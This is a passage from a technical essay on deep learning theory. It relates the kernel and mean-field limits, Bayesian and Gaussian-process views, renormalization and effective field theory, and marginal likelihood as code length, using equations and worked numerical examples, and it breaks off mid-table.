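Learning produces the weights, and the weights implement the trained network. A theory of how weights change during training therefore describes learning at the algorithmic level and the network at the implementational level. The five accounts belong mostly in the left-hand column, while interpretability research belongs mostly in the right-hand one, so we can infer little from the compatibility of physics and biology about how the five accounts relate to one another.

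Some accounts in that column belong to more than one level. The kernel and mean-field accounts follow gradient descent, so they start at the algorithmic level, but in its limit the kernel account also states which function training produces. Research on implicit bias also describes both the procedure and its result. For the four-parameter network, the gradient equations describe the procedure, and the formula for Q identifies which exact fit it produces. The compression account is closest to the computational level because its bound on test error holds regardless of how the network was found, although in practice the message often encodes the weights.

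Singular learning theory is partly about what learning computes and partly about how it is implemented. As a computational theory, it describes how learning turns a prior and some data into a posterior, and where that posterior concentrates. But its central quantity, the learning coefficient, depends on how the parameters encode the function. Replacing the squares in the small network with cubes lowered the learning coefficient of the sparse truth, although the network could still represent exactly the same functions and a purely computational description would not have changed. The coefficient reflects how many settings of the weights realize nearly the same function, which is a matter of implementation.

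At least three accounts therefore apply at the computational level of the learning process. The kernel account, the implicit bias account and singular learning theory can all yield claims about which function training produces. Sherman's rule allows these three to compete, even though it seemed to suggest that the accounts would not conflict.

MacDougall-Shackleton points out that hypotheses at a single level can be compatible, and gives an example from songbirds. When a songbird hears another of its species sing, a gene called ZENK becomes more active in parts of its brain. This may happen because those parts store memories of songs, or because the bird is paying attention. Both hypotheses concern mechanism, and both could be true.

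The small network provides a similar case. If we put a standard Gaussian prior directly on the two coefficients and condition on the single training example, b₁ + 2b₂ = 2, the posterior is a bell curve along the line of exact fits, centred on the kernel account's answer, (0.4, 0.8). The two accounts agree about the average but not about individual runs, since a draw from the posterior can land well away from the centre, while gradient flow from a fixed start always ends at the same point.

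### How one level constrains another

Sherman's rule also protects theories too much. A claim about what a system computes restricts which procedures it can be following, so facts about the procedure can refute the claim. Suppose someone proposes that training computes a random draw from the posterior. This claim is at the computational level, so by Sherman's rule no fact about gradient descent would compete with it. But the proposal implies that repeated training runs produce networks distributed according to the posterior, so it would be false if gradient descent produced a different distribution.

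In the four-parameter network, the runs don't scatter at all, and their end point depends on the starting value, which has no effect on the posterior. Letting the prior change with the starting value could explain a shift in the average, but not the lack of scatter. The proposal that runs follow a posterior is therefore false of this network. Large networks start from random weights and train on random batches, so their runs do differ, and how closely they follow a posterior has to be tested by experiment.

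The refutation does not affect the theorems of singular learning theory, but readers of LawrenceC's second post argued about what those theorems explain. One asked whether the theory had already explained why networks trained by stochastic gradient descent generalize. A commenter sympathetic to the theory replied that it shows how Bayesian learning with very large models need not generalize poorly, but that showing generalization is possible is not enough to explain why it happens. The commenter expects posterior probabilities of regions in parameter space to govern much of what stochastic gradient descent does, but leaves showing this to future work.

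Mitchell objects to Sherman's rule on similar grounds. She argues that if biologists take it as permission to work in isolation, they will miss causes that cross levels. A model of a single cause describes what would happen if nothing else interfered, so models of different causes don't contradict one another. But conflict can arise when someone applies them to an actual case, where several causes act together.

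Her example is the division of labour in insect colonies. One model explains it by self-organization among genetically diverse workers. This explanation can work for honeybees, but it often won't apply to ants, whose colonies usually have very little genetic diversity. Whether the model applies to a colony therefore depends on the colony's genetics, which can't be learned from the model alone. One species of ant turned out to be nearly as diverse as honeybees.

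The same care is needed with neural networks, because knowing whether the fixed-kernel prediction applies to a network requires measuring how far its weights move. The complementary view is most plausible when the accounts are treated as sets of theorems, and less plausible for the explanations that people build from them.

### Equal standing or subordination

Simon and colleagues call the perspectives complementary because each one either seeks a mechanics of learning or would benefit from having one. This makes the perspectives less equal than the word "complementary" suggests. Their discussions of the statistical and information-theoretic perspectives both end by directing the reader to the mechanics of training, and they call such a mechanics "the foundation on which this science will finally be built", meaning the science of deep learning as a whole. They treat interpretability more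 equally, since it supplies phenomena for theorists to explain and receives rigorous definitions in return.

MacDougall-Shackleton warns biologists against ranking the levels, and calls the belief that research at lower levels is inherently better "reductionist snobbery". Simon and colleagues don't claim that lower levels are better, and in the interview Simon recommended studying deep learning at every level of abstraction. Still, their programme treats one kind of explanation as the final account of how the others come to be true.

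This is right for some claims. The claim that training compresses the data failed for the small network with a starting value of 1, and only an analysis of training explains why. But the claim that a short description implies a low test error is a theorem about codes and samples, and it would remain true if engineers replaced gradient descent with another training method.

Some of the evidence that Simon and colleagues collect also favours explanations that leave out detail. Convolutional networks and transformers, two very different architectures, perform about equally well on images when researchers match the computing power, the amount of data and the training recipe. Two different architectures for generating images can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Whatever explains the shared result can't depend on the details that differ. This suggests that a full account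 of one network's training could include many details that don't help explain why the network generalizes. The comparison doesn't show that training itself is irrelevant, because all of these networks learn by some form of gradient descent.

None of the five accounts explains well what is special about true labels for natural images, which is needed to explain the random-label experiment. A commenter on LawrenceC's first review concluded that researchers now need a theory of data more than a better theory of learning. LawrenceC replied that generalization must also depend on the learner, since a rock doesn't generalize however much data one gives it. Simon and colleagues want both kinds of theory, and list a theory of natural data among their open problems.

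## The view that the kernel and mean-field accounts are limits of one theory

When we copied the four-parameter network 10,000 times, the constant multiplying the summed output determined whether training gave the original network's answer or one close to the kernel account's. The choice of this constant also separates the kernel and mean-field accounts in networks with random weights and nonlinear neurons. This suggests that both accounts follow from the same equations and differ only in how the constant changes with width, which is a closer relationship than a division of labour.

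### An adjustable output scale

Fang, Dong and Zhang (2020), in *Mathematical Models of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, write both kinds of network as a single formula with an adjustable scale α. For N hidden neurons and one output, it is

f(x) = (α/N) Σⱼ uⱼ φ(wⱼ·x)

Here wⱼ is the list of weights into neuron j, uⱼ is the weight out of it, and φ is a nonlinear function. All the weights start as independent random numbers of typical size 1. Setting α = √N gives the kernel scaling, and α = 1 gives the mean-field scaling.

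Suppose that training follows gradient flow on half the summed squared error, with learning rate η. By the chain rule, the output at any input x changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), with K(x, z) = η ∇f(x)·∇f(z)

The sum runs over the training examples, and ∇f contains the derivatives of the output with respect to every weight. K is the tangent kernel. This equation is exact at any width, but K depends on the current weights and so generally changes during training. For this network,

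K(x, z) = η(α²/N²) Σⱼ [φ(wⱼ·x)φ(wⱼ·z) + uⱼ² φ′(wⱼ·x)φ′(wⱼ·z)(x·z)]

The first term in the brackets comes from training the outgoing weights and the second from training the incoming ones. If we choose η = N/α², the factor in front becomes 1/N, so the kernel K is an average over neurons and starts out the same size for every α. But each weight moves at a speed proportional to ηα/N = 1/α, so α determines how far the weights have to move to fit the data.

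### Why the kernel stays fixed

Under the kernel scaling, each weight moves by about 1/√N in a training run of fixed length. To see the effect on the output, we can expand it around the starting weights θ₀:

f(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀) + higher-order terms

With 10,000 neurons, each weight moves by about 0.01, and the factor 1/√N reduces its effect on the output to about 0.0001. These effects mostly push the output in the same direction, so 10,000 of them add up to about 1. The second-order terms contain the square of the movement, so they add up to only about 0.01 and vanish as N grows. This leaves a model that is linear in the weights, with a kernel fixed at its starting value. The kernel is also the same for every random start because it is an average over many independent neurons.

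Jacot and colleagues prove this for fully connected networks of any depth, assuming a smooth nonlinearity and a training time that does not grow with the width. They note that the hidden layers still contribute to learning, because the changes in individual neurons' activity have a significant combined effect even though each change shrinks to zero as the width grows. The theorem doesn't give the width needed for a particular data set.

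### Why features move under the mean-field scaling

With α = 1, each weight moves at a speed that doesn't depend on N, so the linear approximation no longer becomes exact as the network widens. The output is now an average over neurons and depends only on their distribution ρ:

f(x) = ∫ u φ(w·x) ρ(w, u) dw du

Gradient flow moves each neuron according to

d(wⱼ, uⱼ)/dt = −∇V(wⱼ, uⱼ), with V(w, u) = Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) u φ(w·xᵢ)

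Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to one neuron's weights, with the errors f(xᵢ) − yᵢ held at their current values. V is low for neurons whose output would help cancel the remaining errors, and every neuron moves downhill on it. Neurons influence one another only through f. Since training neither creates nor destroys neurons, their density changes only as they flow from one region to another:

∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ ∇V)

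This is the mean-field equation for the network, of the type that *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layers Neural Networks* analyses. Its solution can be complicated because V depends on f, which depends on ρ.

The tangent kernel has the same formula as before, except that the average runs over the current distribution of neurons instead of the initial one. So the two accounts share an equation for the output and a formula for the kernel. In *The Influence of Learning Rule on Representation Dynamics in Wide Neural Networks*, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022) extend this description to deep networks. At infinite width, a single kernel governs the output, staying constant during training in the kernel regime and evolving in the mean-field regime. They also analyze several learning rules other than gradient descent, modifying the kernel for each.

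We can recover most of the kernel account from the mean-field equation by making α large, since this divides the neurons' speed by α, but we lose the randomness of the initial function. The output at the start of training has a typical size of α/√N, so if the width becomes infinite before α is made large, every network starts with an output of exactly zero. Under the kernel scaling, α grows along with √N, so each network starts with a different random function. The connection with Bayesian statistics described below depends on this randomness.

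### Yang and Hu's dichotomy

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, use exponents to classify the many other ways to scale a network. Each layer's weight matrix is N^(−a) times its trainable parameters, those parameters start at a typical size of N^(−b), and the learning rate is proportional to N^(−c). The exponents a and b can differ between layers. Different choices of exponents can describe the same training run. For example, raising a and lowering b by the same amount in every layer leaves the run unchanged if c falls by twice that amount.

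Yang and Hu exclude unstable scalings, in which the activations or outputs grow without bound as the network widens, and trivial ones, in which training doesn't change the output in the infinite-width limit. For the rest, they calculate a number r such that the features in the last hidden layer change during training by about N^(−r), where N is the width. Stability requires r to be at least zero. The features still change at infinite width if r is zero, but not if it is positive.

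| Scaling | Multiplier on output layer | Starting size of output parameters | Learning rate | r | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | 1/√N | 1 | Constant | 1/2 | Fixed kernel |
| Standard, two or more hidden layers | 1 | 1/√N | 1/N | 1/2 | Fixed kernel |
| Mean-field, one hidden layer | 1/N | 1 | Proportional to N | 0 | Feature learning |
| Maximal update, any depth | 1/√N | 1/√N | Constant | 0 | Feature learning |

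Yang and Hu introduced the maximal update scaling, which lets every layer change as much as it can without becoming unstable. For one hidden layer, it is equivalent to the mean-field scaling. The standard scaling, which is PyTorch's default, needs a learning rate that shrinks as 1/N to remain stable, which puts it in the kernel regime. This result concerns the infinite-width limit, so it is compatible with the feature learning seen in standard networks of ordinary width.

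By the dichotomy theorem, every stable, nontrivial scaling in this family either learns features or follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but not both. The definitions alone would allow limits that do neither, because Yang and Hu define the kernel regime by how the function changes at each step, without mentioning features. For example, a limit might keep the second-order terms of the expansion above. Each step's effect on the function would then be nonlinear in the error, but the current function alone would still determine the next one. The theorem shows that no scaling in the family has such an infinite-width limit.

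The proof assumes a fully connected network whose activation function is tanh or a smooth approximation to the rectified linear function. Yang and Hu expect the result to hold more generally, but it can't hold for every activation function, because in a linear network with one hidden layer, if only the first layer trains, the features can change while the kernel stays constant. The number of training steps also has to stay fixed as the width grows. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) describes a case where this matters. If the learning rate exceeds about 2 divided by the kernel's largest initial eigenvalue, but training doesn't diverge, the kernel changes by an amount that does not vanish as the width grows, even under a kernel scaling. Yang and Hu discuss a toy model in which a large learning rate moves a network out of the kernel regime, but only after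 a time that grows with the logarithm of the width, so the model doesn't contradict the theorem.

*Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) proves a similar dichotomy for adaptive optimizers, which adjust the step size for each parameter. For these optimizers, the alternative to feature learning is a nonlinear version of the kernel regime.

### Random functions and the Bayesian limit

The kernel and mean-field accounts both describe training, but another infinite-width result describes networks before training and links them to Bayesian statistics. Under the kernel scaling, the initial output is a sum of N independent random terms divided by √N, so by the central limit theorem it has a bell-curve distribution at each input. Jacot and colleagues include a proof that, for networks of any depth, the outputs at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Such a random function is called a Gaussian process,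 and a kernel giving the covariance between its values at different inputs describes it completely. For the two-layer network, this covariance is the average of φ(w·x)φ(w·z), which is the part of the tangent kernel that comes from the outgoing weights.

A Bayesian can use this process as a prior over functions and condition it on the training data. The posterior mean has the same form as the average result of gradient descent in the kernel limit, but with the Gaussian-process kernel in place of the tangent kernel. For a single noiseless training example (x₁, y₁), both have the form y₁ K(x, x₁)/K(x₁, x₁), where K is the corresponding kernel.

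The two kernels can give different predictions. Suppose a network of rectified linear neurons has one training input, of length 1 with target 1, and one test input, of length 1 and at right angles to the first. The Gaussian-process kernel is 1/2 between the training input and itself and 1/(2π) between the two inputs, so the Bayesian prediction is 1/π, or about 0.32. Training the incoming weights as well adds 1/2 to the first value and nothing to the second, so gradient descent predicts about 0.16 on average, half the Bayesian prediction.

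If training changes only the outgoing weights, the kernels are identical, and the predictions of networks trained from different random starts follow exactly the Bayesian posterior. When training changes all the weights to reduce squared error, the predictions still follow a Gaussian process, as *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* shows, but that process is generally not the Bayesian posterior.

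### From the tangent kernel to the posterior

Avidan, Li and Sompolinsky (2023), in *Connecting NTK and NNGP*, obtain both predictions from a single training process. They add random noise of strength T to gradient flow, along with a weight decay penalty proportional to T. The weights Θ follow

dΘ/dt = −∇E(Θ) + noise, with E = ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + (T/2σ²)|Θ|²

If this process runs long enough, the probability of finding the weights at Θ becomes proportional to exp(−E/T), which is the product of two factors. The first, exp(−Σᵢ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²/2T), is the likelihood of the answers if they contain Gaussian noise of variance T. The second, exp(−|Θ|²/2σ²), is a Gaussian prior of variance σ² on each weight. So the process ends up sampling from a Bayesian posterior.

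When T is small, this happens in two phases. At first the error is much larger than the noise and the penalty, so training is almost deterministic and follows the tangent kernel. Once the network nearly fits the data, the remaining error is about as weak as the noise and the penalty. The weights then wander slowly among settings that fit the data, over a time proportional to σ²/T. With σ = 1 and T = 0.001, the second phase takes on the order of a thousand times as long as the first. If the initial weights also have variance 1, the average prediction in the example above would be about 0.16 after the first phase and 0.32 after the second.

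Avidan and colleagues derive exact equations for the whole process in terms of a new kernel that depends on two times. This kernel reduces to the tangent kernel when the two times are equal, and integrating it over a long history gives the Gaussian-process kernel. They also simulated a network with one hidden layer trained to distinguish two classes of CIFAR-10 images. Its training error fell quickly and stayed low, while its test error fluctuated widely as the weights wandered. The second phase could improve or worsen generalization, depending on the nonlinearity, the initialization and the strength of the regularization.

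By the report's working test, the predictions of 0.16 and 0.32 do not conflict, because they describe the network at different times. But the derivation takes the width to infinity while the number of examples stays fixed, and the resulting kernels don't depend on the labels. In this limit, the hidden representations drift at random without adapting to the task. The noise also has the same strength in every direction and never stops, whereas the noise from random batches depends on the data and disappears once the network fits every example exactly. An engineer who stops training soon after the error levels off has no reason to expect the posterior's predictions. *Langevin Learning Dynamics in Lazy and Non-Lazy Wide Neural Networks*, a later workshop abstract by Avidan and Sompolinsky, extends the framework to networks that learn features, but only to linear ones.

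Combining feature learning with the Bayesian picture is harder. Yang and Hu show that in any feature-learning limit of their family, the trained function is deterministic, and they conclude that such limits are incompatible with a Bayesian perspective. This holds for their family, since the trained function has no spread for a posterior to describe, but it doesn't rule out other Bayesian models with feature learning. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* derives one kernel from wide Bayesian networks that learn features and another from gradient flow with weight decay. Both kernels adapt to the task and achieve lower test loss on benchmark data than fixed kernels.

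### Rescaling and adaptation

Theorists also disagree about what feature learning does to a kernel. Some describe the trained network by only rescaling the kernel, and a network described this way generalizes about as well as a Gaussian process. Others let the kernel change direction, so that it becomes more sensitive to the patterns that matter for the task. *From Kernels to Features* (Rubin, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) uses statistical mechanics to derive both descriptions from one theory of the network's probability distribution. Its formulas for the output statistics cover the mean-field scaling, the standard scaling and the range between them. A saddle-point approximation, which replaces a sum over many possibilities with its largest contribution, is enough under the mean-field scaling, but the standard scaling needs additional corrections.

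They find that for a linear network, adaptation has the same effect on the average output as a suitable rescaling. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that a linear model has coefficients b, and that a Gaussian prior on b has covariance C. With noise of variance s², the posterior mean m satisfies

m = Cg, where g = Σᵢ (yᵢ − m·xᵢ)xᵢ/s²

Rescaling sets C to a constant c times the identity matrix, so m = cg. Adaptation could instead widen the prior only along the direction the model has learned, giving C = I + βmmᵀ. The equation becomes m = g + β(m·g)m, so m is again a multiple of g, with c = 1/(1 − βm·g). The two priors lead to the same average prediction for every input, although only the second favours the direction of m.

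Measurements of average outputs can't distinguish between the two descriptions in this case. An experimenter would have to look at the kernel itself or test how the adapted features help with a new task. Rubin and colleagues report that the full theory captures directional changes that no rescaling can reproduce, in both linear and nonlinear networks, so the equivalence is limited to one kind of network and one quantity. Other work on Bayesian networks finds that the output scale plays the same role as in gradient training. According to *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* (2024), shrinking the output strengthens the error signal and makes the kernels adapt more in every layer, even though the scaling applies only to the last layer.

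### Which limit is a given network near?

The kernel and mean-field theorems don't contradict each other, but which better describes an actual network is a factual question that can be tested against definite predictions from the kernel limit. For example, Yang and Hu prove that in this limit, pretraining a network on one task is no better than random initialization for transfer to another, even if all of its weights train on the new task. When pretraining does help in this setting, the kernel limit describes the network poorly, at least for transfer.

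However, an actual network doesn't have a unique infinite-width limit. A network with 10,000 neurons and α = 100 belongs to the sequence in which α = √N, which ends in the kernel regime. It also belongs to the sequence in which α stays at 100, where features move slightly even at infinite width. The dichotomy theorem classifies sequences, so it can't assign this network to either side. When α is held fixed as width grows, values from 100 down to 1 give a continuous range of feature movement, all of which counts as feature learning under the theorem.

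How well a fixed kernel describes a network may change during a single run. According to *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* (2025), Fort and co-workers hypothesized in 2020 that training is highly nonlinear at first and then becomes approximately linear, as in the kernel regime. *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) disputes that there is a sharp transition. In its plots of performance against time, with both on logarithmic scales, the tangent kernel keeps improving throughout most of training.

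So the case for a single theory is strong for the kernel and mean-field accounts, but it covers less of the other three. Singular learning theory, like the Gaussian-process account, describes a posterior, but it fixes the width and lets the number of examples n grow, whereas the Gaussian-process posterior comes from letting the width grow with n fixed. The ratio n/N goes to infinity in the first case and to zero in the second, so a result about one limit need not hold in the other. Connecting them requires an analysis in which width and data grow together.

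## Effective field theory and renormalization as ways to connect descriptions

Physicists often have several theories of one material, and they relate them by the scale at which each holds. *Renormalization Roadmap* (Greenspan, 2025) gives the example of a bridge, which engineers can design without quantum mechanics even though every atom in it obeys quantum laws. An effective theory keeps only the quantities that matter at a chosen scale, and finer details affect it only through a few numbers, such as the stiffness of steel. In an effective field theory, the basic quantity is a function, such as the temperature across a room or a network's output across its possible inputs. Renormalization is a way to calculate how the numbers in an effective theory change with scale.

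Some physicists hope to relate theories of deep learning in the same way, usually starting from the kernel account because it is the easiest to solve. If they succeed, they will be able to derive one description from another and predict where each one fails, which is more than showing that the two are compatible.

### Averaging out detail

A renormalization step averages over the finest details of a system, then adjusts the remaining parameters so that the description remains accurate at larger scales. For example, suppose we have a series of coin flips, with heads scored as +1 and tails as −1. The first step groups the flips into pairs and replaces each pair with its sum divided by √2. This keeps the balance of heads and tails in each pair but loses their order. The next step does the same with pairs of pairs, and so on.

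The variance of the scores stays at 1. The excess kurtosis, which compares a distribution's fourth moment with that of a bell curve, starts at −2 and halves at each step, reaching about −0.002 after ten steps. If the coin is slightly biased, with an average score of 0.01, that average grows by a factor of √2 at each step and reaches 0.32 after ten. Physicists call a quantity relevant if it grows under renormalization, irrelevant if it shrinks and marginal if it stays the same.

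The bell curve is a fixed point, because a step leaves it unchanged. Dice, coins and many other random sources approach the same bell curve once we subtract their averages and rescale them. Physicists call this universality, and systems that approach the same fixed point form a universality class. The Gaussian limit of a wide network's initial output is an example of universality.

### The expansion in one over width

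Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, a book that grew out of research with Boris Hanin, write the probability distribution of the trained network's output as a series in one over the width N:

p(f) = p₀(f) + p₁(f)/N + p₂(f)/N² + …

The first term, p₀, is the infinite-width kernel theory, which needs only the output and its first derivatives with respect to the weights. The p₁ term also needs the second and third derivatives. With this correction, hidden features change during training and the result depends on the learning algorithm. Roberts and Yaida stop at this term, so they treat feature learning as a small departure from the kernel theory.

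One can calculate the distribution of an untrained network's output by renormalization, averaging over the first layer, then the second, and so on, while tracking the typical size of the signals and the strength of the interactions between neurons. The calculation assumes a critical initialization, in which the random weights are tuned so that signals neither grow nor shrink exponentially with depth. The interactions grow relative to the signals at every layer, which makes them "relevant" in the renormalization sense, and their strength depends on the ratio of the network's depth to its width.

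One measure of the interactions is the covariance between the squared signals of two neurons in the same layer, divided by the product of their averages. It is zero at infinite width, where the neurons are independent. To first order in L/N, where L is the number of layers and N is the number of neurons per layer, it is 5L/N for rectified linear networks and (2/3)L/N for networks that use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. For rectified linear networks, we can sum the whole series because each layer multiplies the average squared signal by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/N. For large L and N, the result is exp(5L/N) − 1.

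| Depth / width | Rectified linear, first order | Rectified linear, full series | Tanh, first order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.051 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 5 | 147 | 0.67 |

When the ratio of depth to width is 0.01, the first correction accounts for nearly all of the effect of finite width. At a ratio of 1, it is too small by a factor of about 30 for rectified linear networks. The signal also varies enormously between random initializations at this ratio. In a typical rectified linear network, the squared signal is only about 8% of its average over initializations, because a few networks with huge signals raise the average. Roberts and Yaida find no useful effective theory for networks much deeper than they are wide, although residual connections, which let signals skip layers, extend the range in which their theory works.

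They argue that most networks in practical use have a small ratio of depth to width, so the first correction should describe them well. The network with three hidden layers of 512 units in the random-label experiment has a ratio of about 0.006, which gives a first-order correction of 0.03 before training. But in a discussion below Greenspan and Vaintrob's *Renormalization Redux*, one of the two explains that papers of this type usually also assume a width that is large compared with the number of examples, and adds that neither of them thinks actual AI systems are in this regime. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training examples, almost a hundred for every unit in one of those 512-unit layers.

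### Finite data as a change of ridge

Other calculations keep the infinite-width limit and average over the training data instead. Howard, Jefferson and colleagues (2024), in *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes*, start with the kernel's directions, each of which has a strength λ. Suppose that the training answers contain noise of variance σ². With n examples, the model learns roughly a fraction

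λ / (λ + σ²/n)

of the part of the target along a given direction. Directions with λ far below σ²/n are almost unlearnable, so Howard and colleagues average them out, starting with the weakest. In the simplest case, each one adds its strength to σ², which they call the ridge parameter because it has the same effect as a penalty on large coefficients.

For example, suppose the noise variance is 1 and there are 100 examples. One direction has strength 0.1, and 10,000 others have strength 0.0001 each. If we ignore the weak directions, the formula predicts that the model learns 91% of the target along the strong one. But the weak directions have a combined strength of 1, so averaging them out raises the ridge from 1 to 2, and the fraction falls to 83%. We no longer need to track the weak directions, because a single number, the adjusted ridge, accounts for their effect.

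The method can also predict an effect that the standard theory misses. Howard and colleagues used a fifth-degree polynomial as the target for a model that could represent only linear and quadratic functions. The standard theory predicts an average output of zero, because the polynomial has no linear or quadratic part under the input distribution. Their calculation predicts a slope, which appeared in simulations with 100 examples. The slope is tiny, at most 0.03 for a target whose typical size is about 11.

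They also derive a scaling law for how test error falls as data increase. If the strength of the kth direction falls as k^−(1+β), and the target has the same pattern, a noiseless model's error falls as n^−β, where n is the number of training examples. This agrees with an earlier result that others obtained by a different method. However, the adjusted ridge is about as large as the error, which puts the calculation at the edge of where its approximations hold.

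*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024) reaches similar results with random matrix theory. The correlations among inputs in a finite sample differ from the true correlations by random noise. The paper replaces the sample correlations with the true ones in formulas for average error and changes the ridge parameter to compensate.

A shortage of data can have the same average effect on a model's coefficients as a ridge penalty, even when the fit includes no penalty. For example, when a linear model has 2,000 independent inputs of variance 1 and only 1,000 examples, the examples span half of the dimensions. The coefficients of the exact fit with the smallest norm are therefore on average half their true values. Ridge regression with unlimited data and a penalty of κ multiplies the true coefficients by 1/(1 + κ), which is also a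 half when κ = 1.

*Why Massive AI Models Actually Generalize Better*, a press release in Neuroscience News about the later journal version of this work, says the result may partly explain why large networks don't overfit. In it, Pehlevan suggests that the mechanism in these linear models may also operate in neural networks. Zavatone-Veth more modestly says the model could be a baseline for separating generic features of learning from those that depend on a particular model.

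The baseline is useful, but the headline claim covers much more than ridge regression with fixed features. The adjusted ridge also depends only on the inputs, the original penalty and the number of examples, so it is the same for true and random labels. To explain why true labels lead to better predictions, we still need to know that natural targets lie mostly along the kernel's strong directions.

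### Minimal models

Renormalization also bears on how such a simple model could explain anything about a real network. The philosophers Robert Batterman and Collin Rice discuss a similar case, the lattice gas, in *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014). In this model, imaginary particles hop between the points of a grid and collide according to a few simple rules. No real fluid works this way, but on large scales the lattice gas flows like one. Batterman and Rice argue that the explanation of fluid flow comes from a renormalization argument rather than from the model's resemblance to the parts of a fluid. The argument shows that most differences between the model and the fluid don't affect large-scale flow, so the two belong to one universality class.

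Marc Lange objected in a 2015 reply that membership of a class is symmetrical, so if it were enough for explanation, water would explain the lattice gas just as well as the lattice gas explains water. He also argued that the account may reduce to the opposing view that a model explains its target through the features they share. The renormalization argument for fluids seems to rely on such features, since it requires local interactions, conserved quantities and certain symmetries.

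Roberts and Yaida's calculation gives an example in neural networks. Tanh and sine look very different away from zero, but at critical initialization networks that use them have the same first-order correction, (2/3)L/N. Both functions are smooth and pass through zero with a nonzero slope. As Lange would expect, the explanation is based on these shared features. But we need the calculation to know that these are the features that matter, because it shows that the other differences between the functions stop mattering in deep networks. Rectified linear networks belong to another class, and their correction is also proportional to L/N but with a coefficient of 5.

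This result concerns untrained networks. The evidence of universality in trained networks is mostly observational. Imbue reports that vision and language models develop increasingly similar internal representations as they grow, even when they train on separate data, and calls universality across systems the strongest possible signal that a compact theory exists. But this similarity doesn't show which details are irrelevant. It might arise because the models are trained in similar ways, or because photographs and text describe the same world.

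Replacing the squares in the four-parameter network with cubes changed the learning coefficient for a sparse truth but not the two ends of the implicit bias range. A model can therefore represent a whole class of networks for one quantity but not for another, so the details need checking for each quantity separately.

### The missing notion of scale

In a magnet or a fluid, neighbouring parts interact most strongly. A physicist can average over small blocks, then larger ones, and the blocks still interact mainly with their neighbours. A fully connected network has no such arrangement, because every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. Units can also swap places without changing the function, so a unit's position doesn't indicate which others to group it with. In the discussion below *Renormalization Roadmap*, a defender of the programme accepts that there is "no a priori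 natural way" to measure locality in neural networks, but mentions several options.

Even the direction of renormalization is disputed. One reader of the roadmap argued that a network goes from a fine description to a coarse one, because it turns an image into a label and discards irrelevant details. According to the reply, this can describe a trained network processing an input, but training can go the other way, from a simple description of the data to a more detailed one.

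The choice affects what the theory implies about the kernel limit. A network's departures from a Gaussian shrink when we make it wider at fixed depth, as they did for the coin flips, but grow when we add layers at fixed width. In *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (2021), Roberts therefore calls the infinite-width limit generically an unstable fixed point. Greenspan and Vaintrob count at least three scales of interest (the width, the depth and some characteristic scale of the data) and say they are not sure how these relate in real networks.

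Physicists have substitutes for distance, each with limits. Layers have a natural order, which is enough for Roberts and Yaida's calculation. Howard and colleagues order directions by their strength in the kernel and use the amount of data and noise to decide where to stop averaging. This comes closest to a natural scale, because both the order and the stopping point come from the problem. But the method requires a fixed kernel. If the network learns features, the strengths change during training, and a theorist would need to know what the network will learn before deciding what to average out. Howard and colleagues suggest extending their method to finite networks, and say that future work might identify universality classes for deep networks.

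Greenspan's proposal is broader and less definite. She distinguishes implicit renormalization, a theory of how a network's own representations change during training or use, from explicit renormalization, which would turn those representations into descriptions people can understand. She acknowledges that the explicit version is not guaranteed to match the implicit one.

One reader of *Renormalization Redux* asked how such a theory could describe a tiger, whose tissues are highly specialized, using only chemical data from randomly shuffled points in its body. The reply gave the example of semiconductors, where physicists model nearby impurities individually and treat distant ones as background noise. Interpretability researchers might similarly describe a few circuits exactly and average over the rest. The post calls its research questions "wildly speculative", and this proposal still lacks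 a rule for which circuits count as nearby.

The successful derivations therefore stay close to the kernel account, covering untrained networks, regression with fixed features and small amounts of feature learning. They do not yet cover the mean-field account, in which feature learning is not a small correction, or produce a learning coefficient, which depends on the exact geometry of the parameter settings that fit the data. For these accounts, a connection through renormalization is hoped for but not yet established.

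## Where the Bayesian, PAC-Bayes and compression accounts share their mathematics

By contrast, singular learning theory and the compression account already have a proven connection through p(D), the probability that a Bayesian model assigns to the training data. The same quantity appears in PAC-Bayes theory, which supplies many of the upper bounds on test error that the compression account uses.

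### The marginal likelihood as a code length

Statisticians call p(D) the marginal likelihood, or the evidence:

p(D) = ∫ p(D | θ) p(θ) dθ

The marginal likelihood, p(D), is the probability of getting exactly the data D by drawing parameters from the prior and then data from the resulting model. The free energy, F = −log p(D), takes its name from physics, where an integral of the same form describes a system that exchanges heat with its surroundings. LaMont and Wiggins (2017), in *A correspondence between thermodynamics and inference*, match the number of examples to the inverse of temperature. With few examples, many parameter settings remain plausible, just as a hot system can be in many states.

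In information theory, F is also a code length. Any probability distribution over messages defines a code in which a message of probability Q takes about −log₂ Q bits, and any code that a receiver can decode without ambiguity corresponds to a distribution in this way. Since p(D) is a probability from a distribution over possible data sets, F in bits is the length of the data under the corresponding code, which we can call the Bayesian mixture code. Under the minimum description length principle, a model is better if it allows a shorter message for the data, including the bits needed to describe the model itself.

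For example, suppose a sender must transmit ten yes-or-no labels to a receiver who already has the inputs. They have agreed on three hypotheses and a prior over them. Hypothesis A gives yes and no a probability of 0.5 each for every input. Hypotheses B and C each predict one answer for every input and give that answer a probability of 0.8.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Correct predictions | Probability of the labels | Bits for the labels | Bits including the hypothesis | Posterior |
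|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | None made | 0.0010 | 10.00 | 11.00 | 0.055 |
| B | 1/4 | 8 of 10 | 0.0067 | 7.22 | 9.22 | 0.189 |
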